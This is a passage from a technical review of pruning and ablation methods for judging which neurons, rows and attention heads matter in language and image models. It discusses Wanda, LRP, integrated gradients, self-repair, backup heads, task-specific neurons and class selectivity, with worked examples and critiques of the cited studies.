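| Row-level Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 | 28.5% |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 | 31.6% |
| Weight magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 | 30.8% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave equal probability to all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so pruning by any of the last four scores in the table left the model worse than blind guessing. The differences between those four results mean very little, so the table gives no good reason to prefer mean activation to Wanda.

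This also makes the validity gap misleading when computed from raw perplexities, as Eswar and colleagues do. LRP's gap is 8.3 million, more than five times the consensus's 1.5 million, even though removing LRP's lowest-ranked rows damaged the model far more than removing the consensus's did. The raw gap mostly reflects the damage from removing the highest-ranked rows. Subtracting losses instead puts the consensus first and random deletion close to zero, which is more sensible.

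### Even the best score does a lot of damage

Removing 30% of the rows damaged LLaMA-3.1-8B, whichever of the seven scores was used to choose them. With the consensus, perplexity rose from 10.6 to 66 and task accuracy fell from 67.1% to 39.2%. Models that have collapsed completely still score about 30% on these tests, because most of the questions are multiple choice. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage and guessing is less likely to work, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 9.2%. LRP gave much lower perplexity than random deletion, but no better average task accuracy.

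Smaller cuts are more informative because the model still works. With 10% of the rows removed, task accuracy was 58.4% for integrated gradients and 58.0% for the consensus, compared with 32.5% for LRP and 31.3% for random deletion. This is good evidence that integrated gradients and the consensus rank rows better than chance in this model. Even with these two methods, though, accuracy fell by about 9 points.

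The damage from random deletion varies widely at low rates. Removing 5% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows at random gave a perplexity of 5,647 in one test and 101 in another, even though Eswar and colleagues averaged random results over three seeds. Perhaps the model depends heavily on a few rows, which a random draw may or may not include. LRP's perplexity at 5% was 71, not much better than the lower random result. Removing the 5% of rows that Wanda or weight magnitude ranked lowest gave perplexities above 77,000, so both methods seem to have given some vital rows low scores.

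On all five models, either the consensus or integrated gradients did the least damage when 30% of rows were removed. The order is less consistent at other rates. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the consensus gave a perplexity of 257 at 10% but only 75 at 25%, so removing more rows apparently helped. On Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% that Wanda or mean activation ranked lowest did no measurable damage, with perplexity staying at 19.0 and task accuracy at 69.2%. At the same rate, the consensus raised perplexity to 46 and integrated gradients to 57. Removing 15% by Wanda's ranking raised perplexity to about 15,000.

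Testing Gemma only at 10% would suggest that Wanda and mean activation are the best scores, while testing only at 30% would suggest the opposite. The perfect result at 10% may also be due to how the matrices were counted. Gemma 3 accepts images as well as text, and the study lists 499 weight matrices for its 38 blocks, whereas the other models have exactly seven per block. Some of the extra matrices may belong to the image encoder, which has no effect on text. If so, the rows removed using Wanda and mean activation at 10% may be ones that the test never used.

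### A reproducible ranking can still be wrong

The full test took three to nine hours per model. A quicker check is to compute the scores on two samples of text and see whether the rankings agree. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 passages with rankings from 128 passages that included the original 8, using a correlation where 1 means the order is identical.

| Score | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed |
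|---|---|---|
| Row-level Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

On both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, pruning by the two most reproducible rankings did the most damage. The study's most secure conclusion is that reproducibility does not guarantee validity, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this. Reproducibility measures how little a ranking changes when the calibration data changes, and a ranking can be stable because it hardly uses the data. Weight magnitude uses none, so its ranking is perfectly reproducible, as any fixed ordering of the rows would be.

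An unstable ranking is not necessarily a good one, though. LRP's ranking was the least stable of the five, and it did worse than integrated gradients on this model. Instability can also hurt performance. When the calibration text came from C4, a collection of web pages, instead of Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 98 to 206 for integrated gradients and from 66 to 85 for the consensus, but fell from 830 to 732 for LRP. Anyone pruning with integrated gradients should therefore check that the calibration text resembles the text the model will handle.

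### Choosing layers and choosing rows

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP and integrated gradients rate rows in early and middle layers as more important, while weight magnitude and Wanda give higher scores to rows in late layers. When all rows are ranked together, a score could do well just by keeping the early layers intact, because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The layer-matched controls test this by removing as many rows from each layer as the score does, but choosing those rows at random.

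| Rows removed (lowest 30%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B perplexity | Qwen3-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LRP's own choice | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, LRP's count per layer | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients' own choice | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, integrated gradients' count per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Random rows, no matching | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |

Removing random rows did less damage than removing the rows LRP chose, when both methods took the same number from each layer. LRP's advantage over ordinary random deletion therefore seems to come from how many rows it removes from each layer, and its choice of rows within a layer added nothing useful at this pruning rate. The study counts each weight matrix as a layer, so the advantage probably depends on the kind of matrix as well as the depth. Random deletions vary so much that the gap between 459 and 830 may not be reliable, but LRP clearly failed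 to beat the matched random control on either model.

Integrated gradients passed the same test by a wide margin. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, using only its layer counts lowered perplexity from 762,286 to 1,301, and also using its choice of rows lowered it to 98. Layer allocation therefore explains much of its success too, but this score also contains information about individual rows.

Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus's perplexity of 66 and conclude that layer allocation alone does not explain the consensus's success. They are probably right, although a control with the consensus's own layer counts would test this more directly. But the comparison obscures LRP's failure, because LRP's control should be compared with LRP's own perplexity of 830.

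Another control shuffled the ranks from integrated gradients before averaging them with LRP's. It reached a perplexity of 119, so mixing LRP with noise was much better than using LRP alone. If the shuffling runs across the whole model, a row in the top 22% of LRP's ranking can never have a low enough average to be among the 30% removed. The control therefore protects LRP's highest-ranked rows and chooses partly at random among the rest. This would explain the improvement if LRP is quite good at identifying vital rows but poor at ordering the less important ones, as may be the case. Replacing the noise with the real ranks from integrated gradients improved perplexity from 119 to 66.

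The study's lowest perplexities come from masks that combine the two scores in other ways, but these masks do not remove 30% of the rows. Removing only rows in the bottom 30% of both rankings gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the intact model's. The overlap between the rankings suggests that this removes about 20% of the rows. The result is still surprising, because removing the 5% that the consensus ranks lowest raised perplexity to 12.6, and most of those rows should also be in the overlap. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

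Removing the rows in LRP's bottom 30% but outside integrated gradients' bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 28. Eswar and colleagues take this to mean that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than those on which they agree. But these are only about 10% of all rows, and removing 10% of rows with the ordinary consensus mask gave a perplexity of 16.2. The disagreement mask therefore looks worse when the two masks remove about the same number of rows.

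### Was the test fair to Wanda?

The poor result for Wanda applies to an adaptation of the method. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the original, which scores individual weights. It compares each weight only with others in the same row of the weight matrix, meaning those that feed the same output. At 50% sparsity, for example, every row loses half its weights and no row disappears.

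Eswar and colleagues needed a score for whole rows, so they added up the Wanda scores of the weights in each row and ranked all the rows in the model together. But Wanda's scores are meant for choosing between weights within a row, and the original method doesn't imply that a row with a small total is safe to delete. A row's total roughly reflects how large its output could be, not how much later layers depend on it.

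Global ranking adds a further problem. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, warn that the typical size of their own importance score varies greatly between layers and between types of component. Ranking everything together without correction can therefore remove far too much from whichever layers happen to have small numbers. They correct for this by subtracting each layer's average score and dividing by its standard deviation:

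*Ŝ_i = (S_i − mean of the layer) / (standard deviation of the layer)*

If scores are standardised within each layer, a row ranks low only if its score is low compared with others in that layer. Standardising could also improve mean activation, since the activations that transformers pass between layers typically grow with depth, as Pochinkov and colleagues note. Repeating the deletion test with standardised scores would show whether Wanda and mean activation rank rows badly within layers or only produce scores that can't be compared across layers.

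Some evidence suggests that Wanda can work for structured pruning. An and colleagues adapted it to remove whole structures from LLaMA-7B, and pruning 30% raised perplexity from 12.6 to 38.9. Their own method, which also adds a bias to replace the average contribution of the removed parts, reached 17.6. The row-deletion study used a different model and removed different parts, so its perplexity of 360,083 is not directly comparable. Still, the gap between 38.9 and 360,083 is too large to blame on Wanda's basic idea without first checking how that study adapted it.

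### Deleting rows to change a behaviour

A score might be high for rows that matter for language in general but low for those involved in a particular behaviour. Eswar and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on refusal of harmful requests, using models that already follow instructions. They scored rows by contrasting harmful requests with matched harmless ones, then zeroed the highest-scoring rows to see whether the model would refuse harmful requests more often. A separate classifier judged whether each response was a refusal.

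The layer-matched control zeroed the same number of rows in each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the rows were chosen at random, three times for each category. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model refused.

| Category | Share of rows zeroed | Rows chosen by LRP | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
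| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Before the edit, the model refused 48.8% of the hate requests and 2.4% of the legal ones. Editing the selected rows had a large effect that editing random rows in the same layers did not reproduce, so the choice of rows within layers mattered here. LRP passed this test even though it failed the layer-matched control for general language modelling.

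The comparison slightly favours LRP because the experimenters tuned the settings for LRP but not for the controls. For each category, they picked the setting with the highest refusal rate from a grid of 36, subject to limits on perplexity and on refusal of harmless requests, and used the same setting for the controls. However, neighbouring settings usually gave refusal rates within 10 to 20 points of the best one, and the gaps between LRP and its controls were at least 45 points, so selection alone is unlikely to explain those gaps.

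It is less clear how specific the edit was to harmful requests. On the matched harmless requests, the edited model refused under 5% in every category. On a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, the edits based on LRP, integrated gradients or the consensus raised refusals from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits may have made the model more likely to refuse requests with alarming wording as well as those that are actually harmful. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 points, from a baseline of 51%. The medical and legal edits that removed 10% of the rows lowered it to zero. These last two edits show that the choice of rows affects refusal, but they did so much general damage that they provide little evidence for or against a separate refusal mechanism.

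Eswar and colleagues call the selected rows "sufficient" in the sense that zeroing them is enough to produce refusal, not that the rows can support refusal on their own. The zeroed rows no longer do anything, so they cannot be producing the new refusals. More likely, they had been suppressing refusal, or their absence changed how the remaining rows worked.

Different sets of rows can also have a similar effect. LRP and integrated gradients both increased refusal on all four models tested, but the top 1% of rows chosen by the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6%. This is the number of shared rows divided by the number of distinct rows across both sets, so for sets of equal size, about 6% to 11% of each set was shared. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, edits based on the two methods raised refusal of hate requests to 82.4% and 84.4%. Finding one set of rows that works therefore doesn't show that it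 is *the* refusal mechanism, and the experimenters explicitly avoid claiming this.

The model's redundancy remains uncertain because removing different rows can silence the same neuron. If LRP picks a neuron's row in one input matrix and integrated gradients picks its row in the other, the two methods have chosen different rows but silence the same neuron. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, 77.6% of LRP's top rows were in those two matrices. Counting the neurons that each method silences would give a fairer measure of overlap.

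### When damage comes from unfamiliar activations

A long-standing objection to deletion tests is that deleting parts of a network can produce internal states that never occurred in training. Performance may then drop because later layers receive unusual inputs, even if the deleted parts carried little useful information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be for deleted pixels in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a fixed value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way scored 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the drop to 0.5% came mainly from the original classifier's unfamiliarity with the altered pictures.

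They also built a small dataset with 16 input features, only 4 of them informative, and deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order. Removing the highest-ranked features from a trained model reduced its accuracy quickly, which made the wrong ranking look right. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone. Their protocol, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore removes the highest-ranked features from both the training and the test data and trains a new model each time. When they applied it to image classifiers, several popular methods for ranking pixels, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings.

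Retraining in ROAR can remove the disruption caused by deletion, but the retrained model is no longer the one that produced the ranking, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore measures what a new model could learn without the deleted parts rather than what the original model uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the protocol has a persistent bias related to the blurriness of the rankings.

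Eswar and colleagues did not retrain, and they give four reasons why unfamiliar activations do not explain their results. First, the validity gap compares two deletions of equal size, so they argue that any general disruption cancels out. Second, random deletion has a gap near zero, so in their view deletion alone does not create the difference. Third, editing random rows in the same layers did not make the model refuse. Fourth, the successful edits kept perplexity low and left most harmless requests answered, which would be unlikely if the model were broken.

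The cancellation argument is weak because deleting equal numbers of rows need not cause equal shocks. A row with a large, constant output, like neuron 1 in the three-neuron example, carries no information about the input, but deleting it can disrupt every later layer. Scores that rank such rows highly will have a large validity gap, partly because of the shock. The random control doesn't solve this, because its gap is near zero whenever two random deletions do similar damage, however much of that damage comes from unfamiliar activations.

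The behaviour-level arguments are stronger. To explain the results, general damage would have to increase refusal of harmful requests when the rows are selected with LRP but not when they are selected at random from the same layers, and leave the model fluent in both cases. This is hard to believe for the hate and crime edits, where perplexity stayed within a few points of the original.

Comparing replacement values gives a rough estimate of the shock without retraining. Pochinkov and colleagues reason that setting a neuron to any constant removes the same information, so differences in damage between constants must come from how unusual the resulting activations are. When they set half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons to constants, zero lowered accuracy by 3.3 points more than each neuron's most common value did. So at least 3.3 points of the 12-point loss from zeroing came from the choice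 of zero, and possibly more, since the most common value is not necessarily the least disruptive constant.

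## Testing single neurons, groups and task-specific sets

The deletion test removes many neurons at once, but interpretability researchers often make claims about a single neuron. Silencing that neuron alone can overstate or understate its importance, because the damage from removing several neurons is usually not the sum of the damage from removing each one.

### Backups and cancelling pairs

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two activations, both equal to 3. The loss is again half the squared error, and the target is the current output. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 3 and the loss at 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to ½ × 3² = 4.5. Testing the neurons one at a time makes both look useless because each is a backup for the other.

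Suppose the output is the sum of two neurons' contributions, +3 and −3. Removing either neuron changes the output by 3 and raises the loss by 4.5, so testing them one at a time makes both look important. But removing both leaves the output at 0 and the loss unchanged.

The interaction between two neurons is the cost of removing both minus the two separate costs:

*I = C(both) − C(1) − C(2)*

The interaction is 4.5 for the backups and −9 for the cancelling pair. A positive interaction means that testing the neurons one at a time underestimates how much the network depends on the pair, and a negative one means that it overestimates this.

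For the cancelling pair, the *H_ij* terms that Optimal Brain Damage drops add up to −9, which equals the interaction. The pruning method in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) includes these terms. It searches for sets of weights whose joint removal only slightly increases a quadratic estimate of the loss, and can then adjust the remaining weights.

### Self-repair

Silencing one component of a deep network also changes the inputs to later components, and their response can offset some of the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this effect, called self-repair, in a language model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. They tracked the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability.

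For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly silences units, so dropout cannot be the cause.

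The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads copy that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one. Silencing the three heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Silencing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. With the three heads silenced but the backups frozen at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had been compensating for part of the loss.

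Scores computed on the intact model can miss a backup. Suppose the activations in the backup example are 3 and 2 instead of 3 and 3. Removing the less active neuron then has no effect, just like removing a neuron with no outgoing connections. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so no score based on those three measures can tell them apart. The difference appears only after the more active neuron is removed, when removing the less active one has an additional effect of 4.

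Their method therefore compares each head's ablation effect before and after removing a known group of heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for guessing. The method needs a known group to start from. It also did less well elsewhere, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between the score and the measured repair across twelve tests covering four kinds of head.

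Self-repair is also less consistent on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) silenced individual attention heads in several models on up to a million tokens. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is silenced, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

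Part of this compensation arises because the model divides its running total by the total's overall size before producing logits. Silencing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, although they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also point out that importance is very unevenly spread, so partial compensation should rarely hide the components that matter most, though borderline components are more likely to be hidden.

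Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it in an image model after whole blocks are ablated, and finds that it depends on what the block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

### Standing counterweights

Some later components that appear to repair a loss may only be doing what they always do. Rushing and Nanda describe a case of partial cancellation, in which one component adds some amount to a logit and a later one subtracts 70% of it in response. Deleting the first component therefore lowers the logit by only 30% of its contribution, with no backup involved. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 small name task to two heads that suppress in this way.

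Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that standing counterweights explain self-repair more generally. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a task of classifying statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons with a large effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value towards the value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. If a backup switches on after a loss, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed nearly straight lines:

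*E(λ) = own + γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 at the core neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between them. A counterweight has a negative slope *γ*. Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not apply to the rest of the network.

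This is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task. It can also be reconciled with the GPT-2 results, because the backup heads in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues silenced more of the main heads. Either way, ablating one component measures its net effect after later layers have responded.

The *λ* scale also shows a problem with setting activations to zero, as pruning does. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Zero lies beyond the false value, at *λ* = −2 for the true statement and *λ* = 2 for the false one. Deleting this neuron therefore pushes the network towards "false" on both statements, even if the experimenter meant only to remove information.

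### Which tokens to score

In a language model, the measured damage also depends on which tokens the experimenter scores. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this on four small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two are DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, distilled from a larger reasoning model (trained to imitate it). The other two are Qwen2.5 instruction-following models of the same sizes.

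Mishra defined an attention head's importance as the rise in loss on a chosen set of tokens after mean ablation, using 128 correctly solved school mathematics problems. On the tokens of the final answer, the model usually only has to copy, because the written reasoning already contains the answer. The average loss on these tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability above 99.6%. Removing the reasoning from the context raised the loss by 1.2 to 1.7. In the two distilled models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the importance measured on answer tokens.

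Mishra then pruned whole heads, ranking them by either the answer tokens or the reasoning tokens. For each comparison, Mishra removed enough heads to halve the model's accuracy under the reasoning-token ranking.

| Model | Heads removed | Original accuracy | Advantage of scoring reasoning tokens (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
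| Instruct, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Instruct, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The advantage is clear in the two small models, where it appeared with all five calibration samples. The 7B results are inconclusive because Mishra used only three samples there, and on the distilled model the difference ranged from −19 to +23 points.

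Even with the better ranking, removing only 12% to 15% of the heads halved accuracy. Mishra compared the rankings only at this point, where accuracy was falling steeply, so the gap may be smaller when fewer heads are removed. Ranking heads by weight magnitude did worse still, leaving about 1% accuracy on the small distilled model. Removing randomly chosen heads as a comparison would have shown whether the answer-token ranking contains any information at all.

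The near-zero loss on answer tokens can't fully explain why ranking heads by those tokens worked badly, though Mishra argues that it left most heads in almost arbitrary order. A third ranking scored the answer tokens with the reasoning removed, where the loss is far from zero, and it did about as badly, at 27.6 and 35.9 points below the reasoning-token ranking in the two small models. The reasoning tokens probably work better because the accuracy test requires the model to write out its reasoning, which neither answer-based ranking measures directly. Mishra also predicted that models with more concentrated importance would lose more accuracy, but the results did not support this.

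Mishra warns against using perplexity alone to judge pruned reasoning models, but the evidence is mixed. On the small distilled model, pruning by answer tokens raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24, so the damage was visible in perplexity. The two measures conflicted only on the 7B instruct model, where the answer-token ranking gave a slightly lower loss but 20.5 points lower accuracy, and that accuracy gap is uncertain. The LRP results of Eswar and colleagues are stronger evidence for the warning, because lower perplexity brought no gain in task accuracy.

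### From one neuron to groups of 100

Mishra also tested feed-forward neurons, in one model family. The small distilled model has 8,960 of these neurons per layer and 250,880 in total. Silencing a single neuron changed the loss on reasoning tokens by a median of 0.000024. A sham change about the size of a rounding error moved the loss by 0.0001, so the typical neuron's effect was too small to measure. Mishra then ranked the neurons by importance on each half of the calibration data and checked whether the rankings agreed.

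| Neurons silenced together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For groups larger than 100, the correlation stayed above 0.8. Rankings of single neurons by this method are therefore mostly noise in this model, but some single neurons could still have measurable effects. The median describes a typical neuron, and a rank correlation across many neurons mostly reflects the order of those that do almost nothing, so both figures could look much the same even if twenty neurons had large and stable effects. Comparing the top twenty neurons from each half of the data would be a better way to look for them.

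Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, and a single one can matter a great deal. In a preliminary test, Mishra silenced the head that dominated the small distilled model's answer-token ranking, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. The equivalent test on the 7B model also brought accuracy close to zero, but silencing a randomly chosen early head in that model also lowered accuracy by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from these tests because they lack proper controls.

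### Do the single effects really cancel?

Mishra attributes the poor single-neuron results to cancellation, based on evidence from 50 groups of 100 neurons. Silencing a whole group raised the loss in 45 of them, but the summed effects of silencing each neuron alone were negative in all 50. The sum was typically about ten times as large in magnitude as the group's effect.

The measured effects of removing single neurons clearly fail to predict the effects of removing groups, but the pattern does not look like cancellation. In the earlier example, removing the cancelling pair does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each neuron alone. Here, removing the group usually does more damage than the sum, because the sum is negative and the group's damage is positive. This is the direction expected if neurons back each other up. Taken literally, the negative sums would also mean that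 the average neuron makes the model's predictions slightly worse.

Systematic measurement error is a plausible alternative explanation. Mishra reports that group effects cross the measurement floor of 0.0001 at about 100 neurons. If the sums of single-neuron effects are ten times that size, they are roughly −0.001, or about −0.00001 per neuron, a tenth of the floor. Purely random errors would make about half of the sums positive. But a small error in the same direction for every neuron would be counted 100 times in the sum and only once in a single measurement of the whole group.

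Such an error could come from the low-precision arithmetic Mishra used to run the models, or from the method used to estimate the effects. Mishra describes the single-neuron effects as ablation effects, but names attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, as the method for neurons. If the sums use that approximation, they account for the slope of the loss but not its curvature, so they could be slightly negative even when removing many neurons raises the loss. The approximation also failed Mishra's validation test, with a rank correlation of 0.65 against true ablation. Mishra gives this failure as the reason for reporting neuron results only for groups, yet the cancellation test depends on single-neuron effects.

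Repeating the single ablations at higher precision would help show whether the sums reflect measurement error. Adding up the effects of 100 sham changes would also help, because a similarly negative total would suggest measurement error. Mishra worked alone and tested only mathematics problems, so the result also needs independent replication on other tasks and model families.

### Task-specific and general importance

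A neuron can matter for reasoning because it matters for everything the model does. To look for neurons specific to reasoning, Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance on matched non-reasoning text from its importance on reasoning text. The table compares how much the loss on reasoning tokens rose after silencing the neurons that scored highest with this subtraction and after silencing those that scored highest without it.

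| Share of neurons silenced | Highest "reasoning-specific" importance | Highest general importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Removing random groups of neurons raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085, so both scores identify neurons that matter. When pruning, it makes sense to protect the generally important neurons, because losing them does more damage. For attention heads, the reasoning-specific ranking differed from the general ranking about as much as reasoning-specific rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other.

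However, the neuron test provides little evidence about whether reasoning-specific neurons exist, because it measures only damage to reasoning. A score chosen to find neurons that matter for reasoning should do best on that measure. A specific set might damage reasoning less and other tasks hardly at all, so a test of specificity has to measure damage on other tasks too. The refusal experiments included such a comparison, using matched harmful and harmless requests.

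Onami and colleagues made this comparison in seven language models across seven tasks, including law, medicine, mathematics and translation. They silenced the 0.5% of neurons with the highest gradient-times-activation scores for one task, then tested the model on all seven. In three models, this mostly damaged performance on the task used to select the neurons. In the two Qwen3 models, performance on nearly every task fell close to zero. When they spared the neurons that ranked in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks, the damage became largely task-specific in the Qwen3 models too. In Qwen3-8B, this meant sparing 316 of the 5,529 selected neurons, or about 6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, all seven tasks had 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons in common.

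These results are compatible with Mishra's. The neurons whose removal does the most damage may serve many tasks, while others have narrower effects that become visible when the shared neurons are not pruned.

Some of the accuracy scores are far below chance, though. GPT-OSS-20B originally scored 11.2% on PIQA, where guessing between the two answer choices would give 50%. Silencing random neurons raised the score to 38.9%. In most models, silencing the selected neurons brought multiple-choice scores close to zero. The models had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring method recognised. If so, some of the neurons that look specific to law or medicine may instead be specific to an answer format.

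*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharper separation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Replacing the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for language tasks with their values on an alternative input lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks but only 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. The replacement values push the model towards the wrong answer, so the large drop partly reflects misleading information rather than the loss of the neurons. For circuits made of neurons, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that specificity was similar under zero and mean ablation, and slightly higher under mean ablation, so the specificity does not seem to be a side effect of setting activations to zero.

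### When a single neuron is measurable

Ahmad and colleagues show that a single neuron in a language model can have a measurable effect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing one neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the margin between "true" and "false". In the other three models, replacing the activations of two neurons removed 54% to 57%. This intervention reverses the neuron's signal. If the margin changes roughly in proportion to the signal, erasing the signal would remove about half as much, which is still a large effect for one neuron.

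Mishra averaged over all the tokens in a chain of reasoning, so a neuron that matters for only a few of them would barely change the result. Ahmad and colleagues used matched pairs of statements and measured a single decision. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also found measurable effects in small groups by focusing on narrow behaviours. One group of nine neurons handles the plural "-s", and another of seven handles copying from earlier text. The experimenters silenced every possible subset of these groups, which is practical for nine neurons (512 subsets) but not for 100. They used only prompts on which the whole group had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, so the results don't show how often the group matters in ordinary text.

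A claim that one neuron in a language model matters is plausible if it concerns a narrow behaviour and the effect recurs on new examples. The case for calling a neuron unimportant is much weaker if it rests on pruning having barely changed the average loss. The effect may be too small to measure, or another component may have compensated for the missing neuron.

The effect of removing one channel from an image network can be easier to measure because there are far fewer channels. Bauvin and colleagues count 2,880 in all of ResNet-18, less than a third of the neurons in one layer of Mishra's 1.5B model. If importance were spread evenly within each network, a channel would have about 87 times the share of a neuron in that model. Removing a channel also changes the next layer's input at many positions in the image. Image classifiers are therefore more practical for testing whether class-selective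 neurons matter, although a channel that can be removed alone without harm may still be a backup for another.

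## Checking whether interpretable neurons are the important ones

Researchers who find a neuron that responds to cats often expect the network to rely on it. If interpretable neurons do most of the computation, removing them should do more damage than removing other neurons. But they may be no more important than the rest, just easier to notice, in which case studying only them would give a misleading picture of the network.

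Most tests of these expectations use image classifiers and measure class selectivity, which compares a neuron's response to one class with its response to all the others.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

*SI = (μ_max − μ_others) / (μ_max + μ_others)*

Here *μ_max* is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ_others* is its average activation across all other classes. For a channel in a convolutional network, the activation is first averaged over all positions in the image. The index runs from 0, when the average is the same for every class, to 1, when only one class activates the neuron.

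Suppose a neuron's average activation is 4 on cats, 1 on dogs and 0 on cars. Then *μ_others* is 0.5, and the index is (4 − 0.5) / (4 + 0.5), or 0.78. A second neuron averages 4 on both cats and dogs and 0 on cars. Its index is (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.33, although "animal" would be a good name for it. A low index therefore doesn't mean a neuron is uninterpretable.

The index also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If all the cat neuron's activations were 100 times smaller, its index would still be 0.78, but it would have far less influence on the next layer. The formula doesn't guarantee that a selective neuron is important, so checking whether it is requires an experiment.

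### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues set one neuron or channel to zero at a time and measured the effect on the test loss. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this effect and the neuron's selectivity, which is 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect on the loss when set to zero. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels mattered no more than unselective ones.

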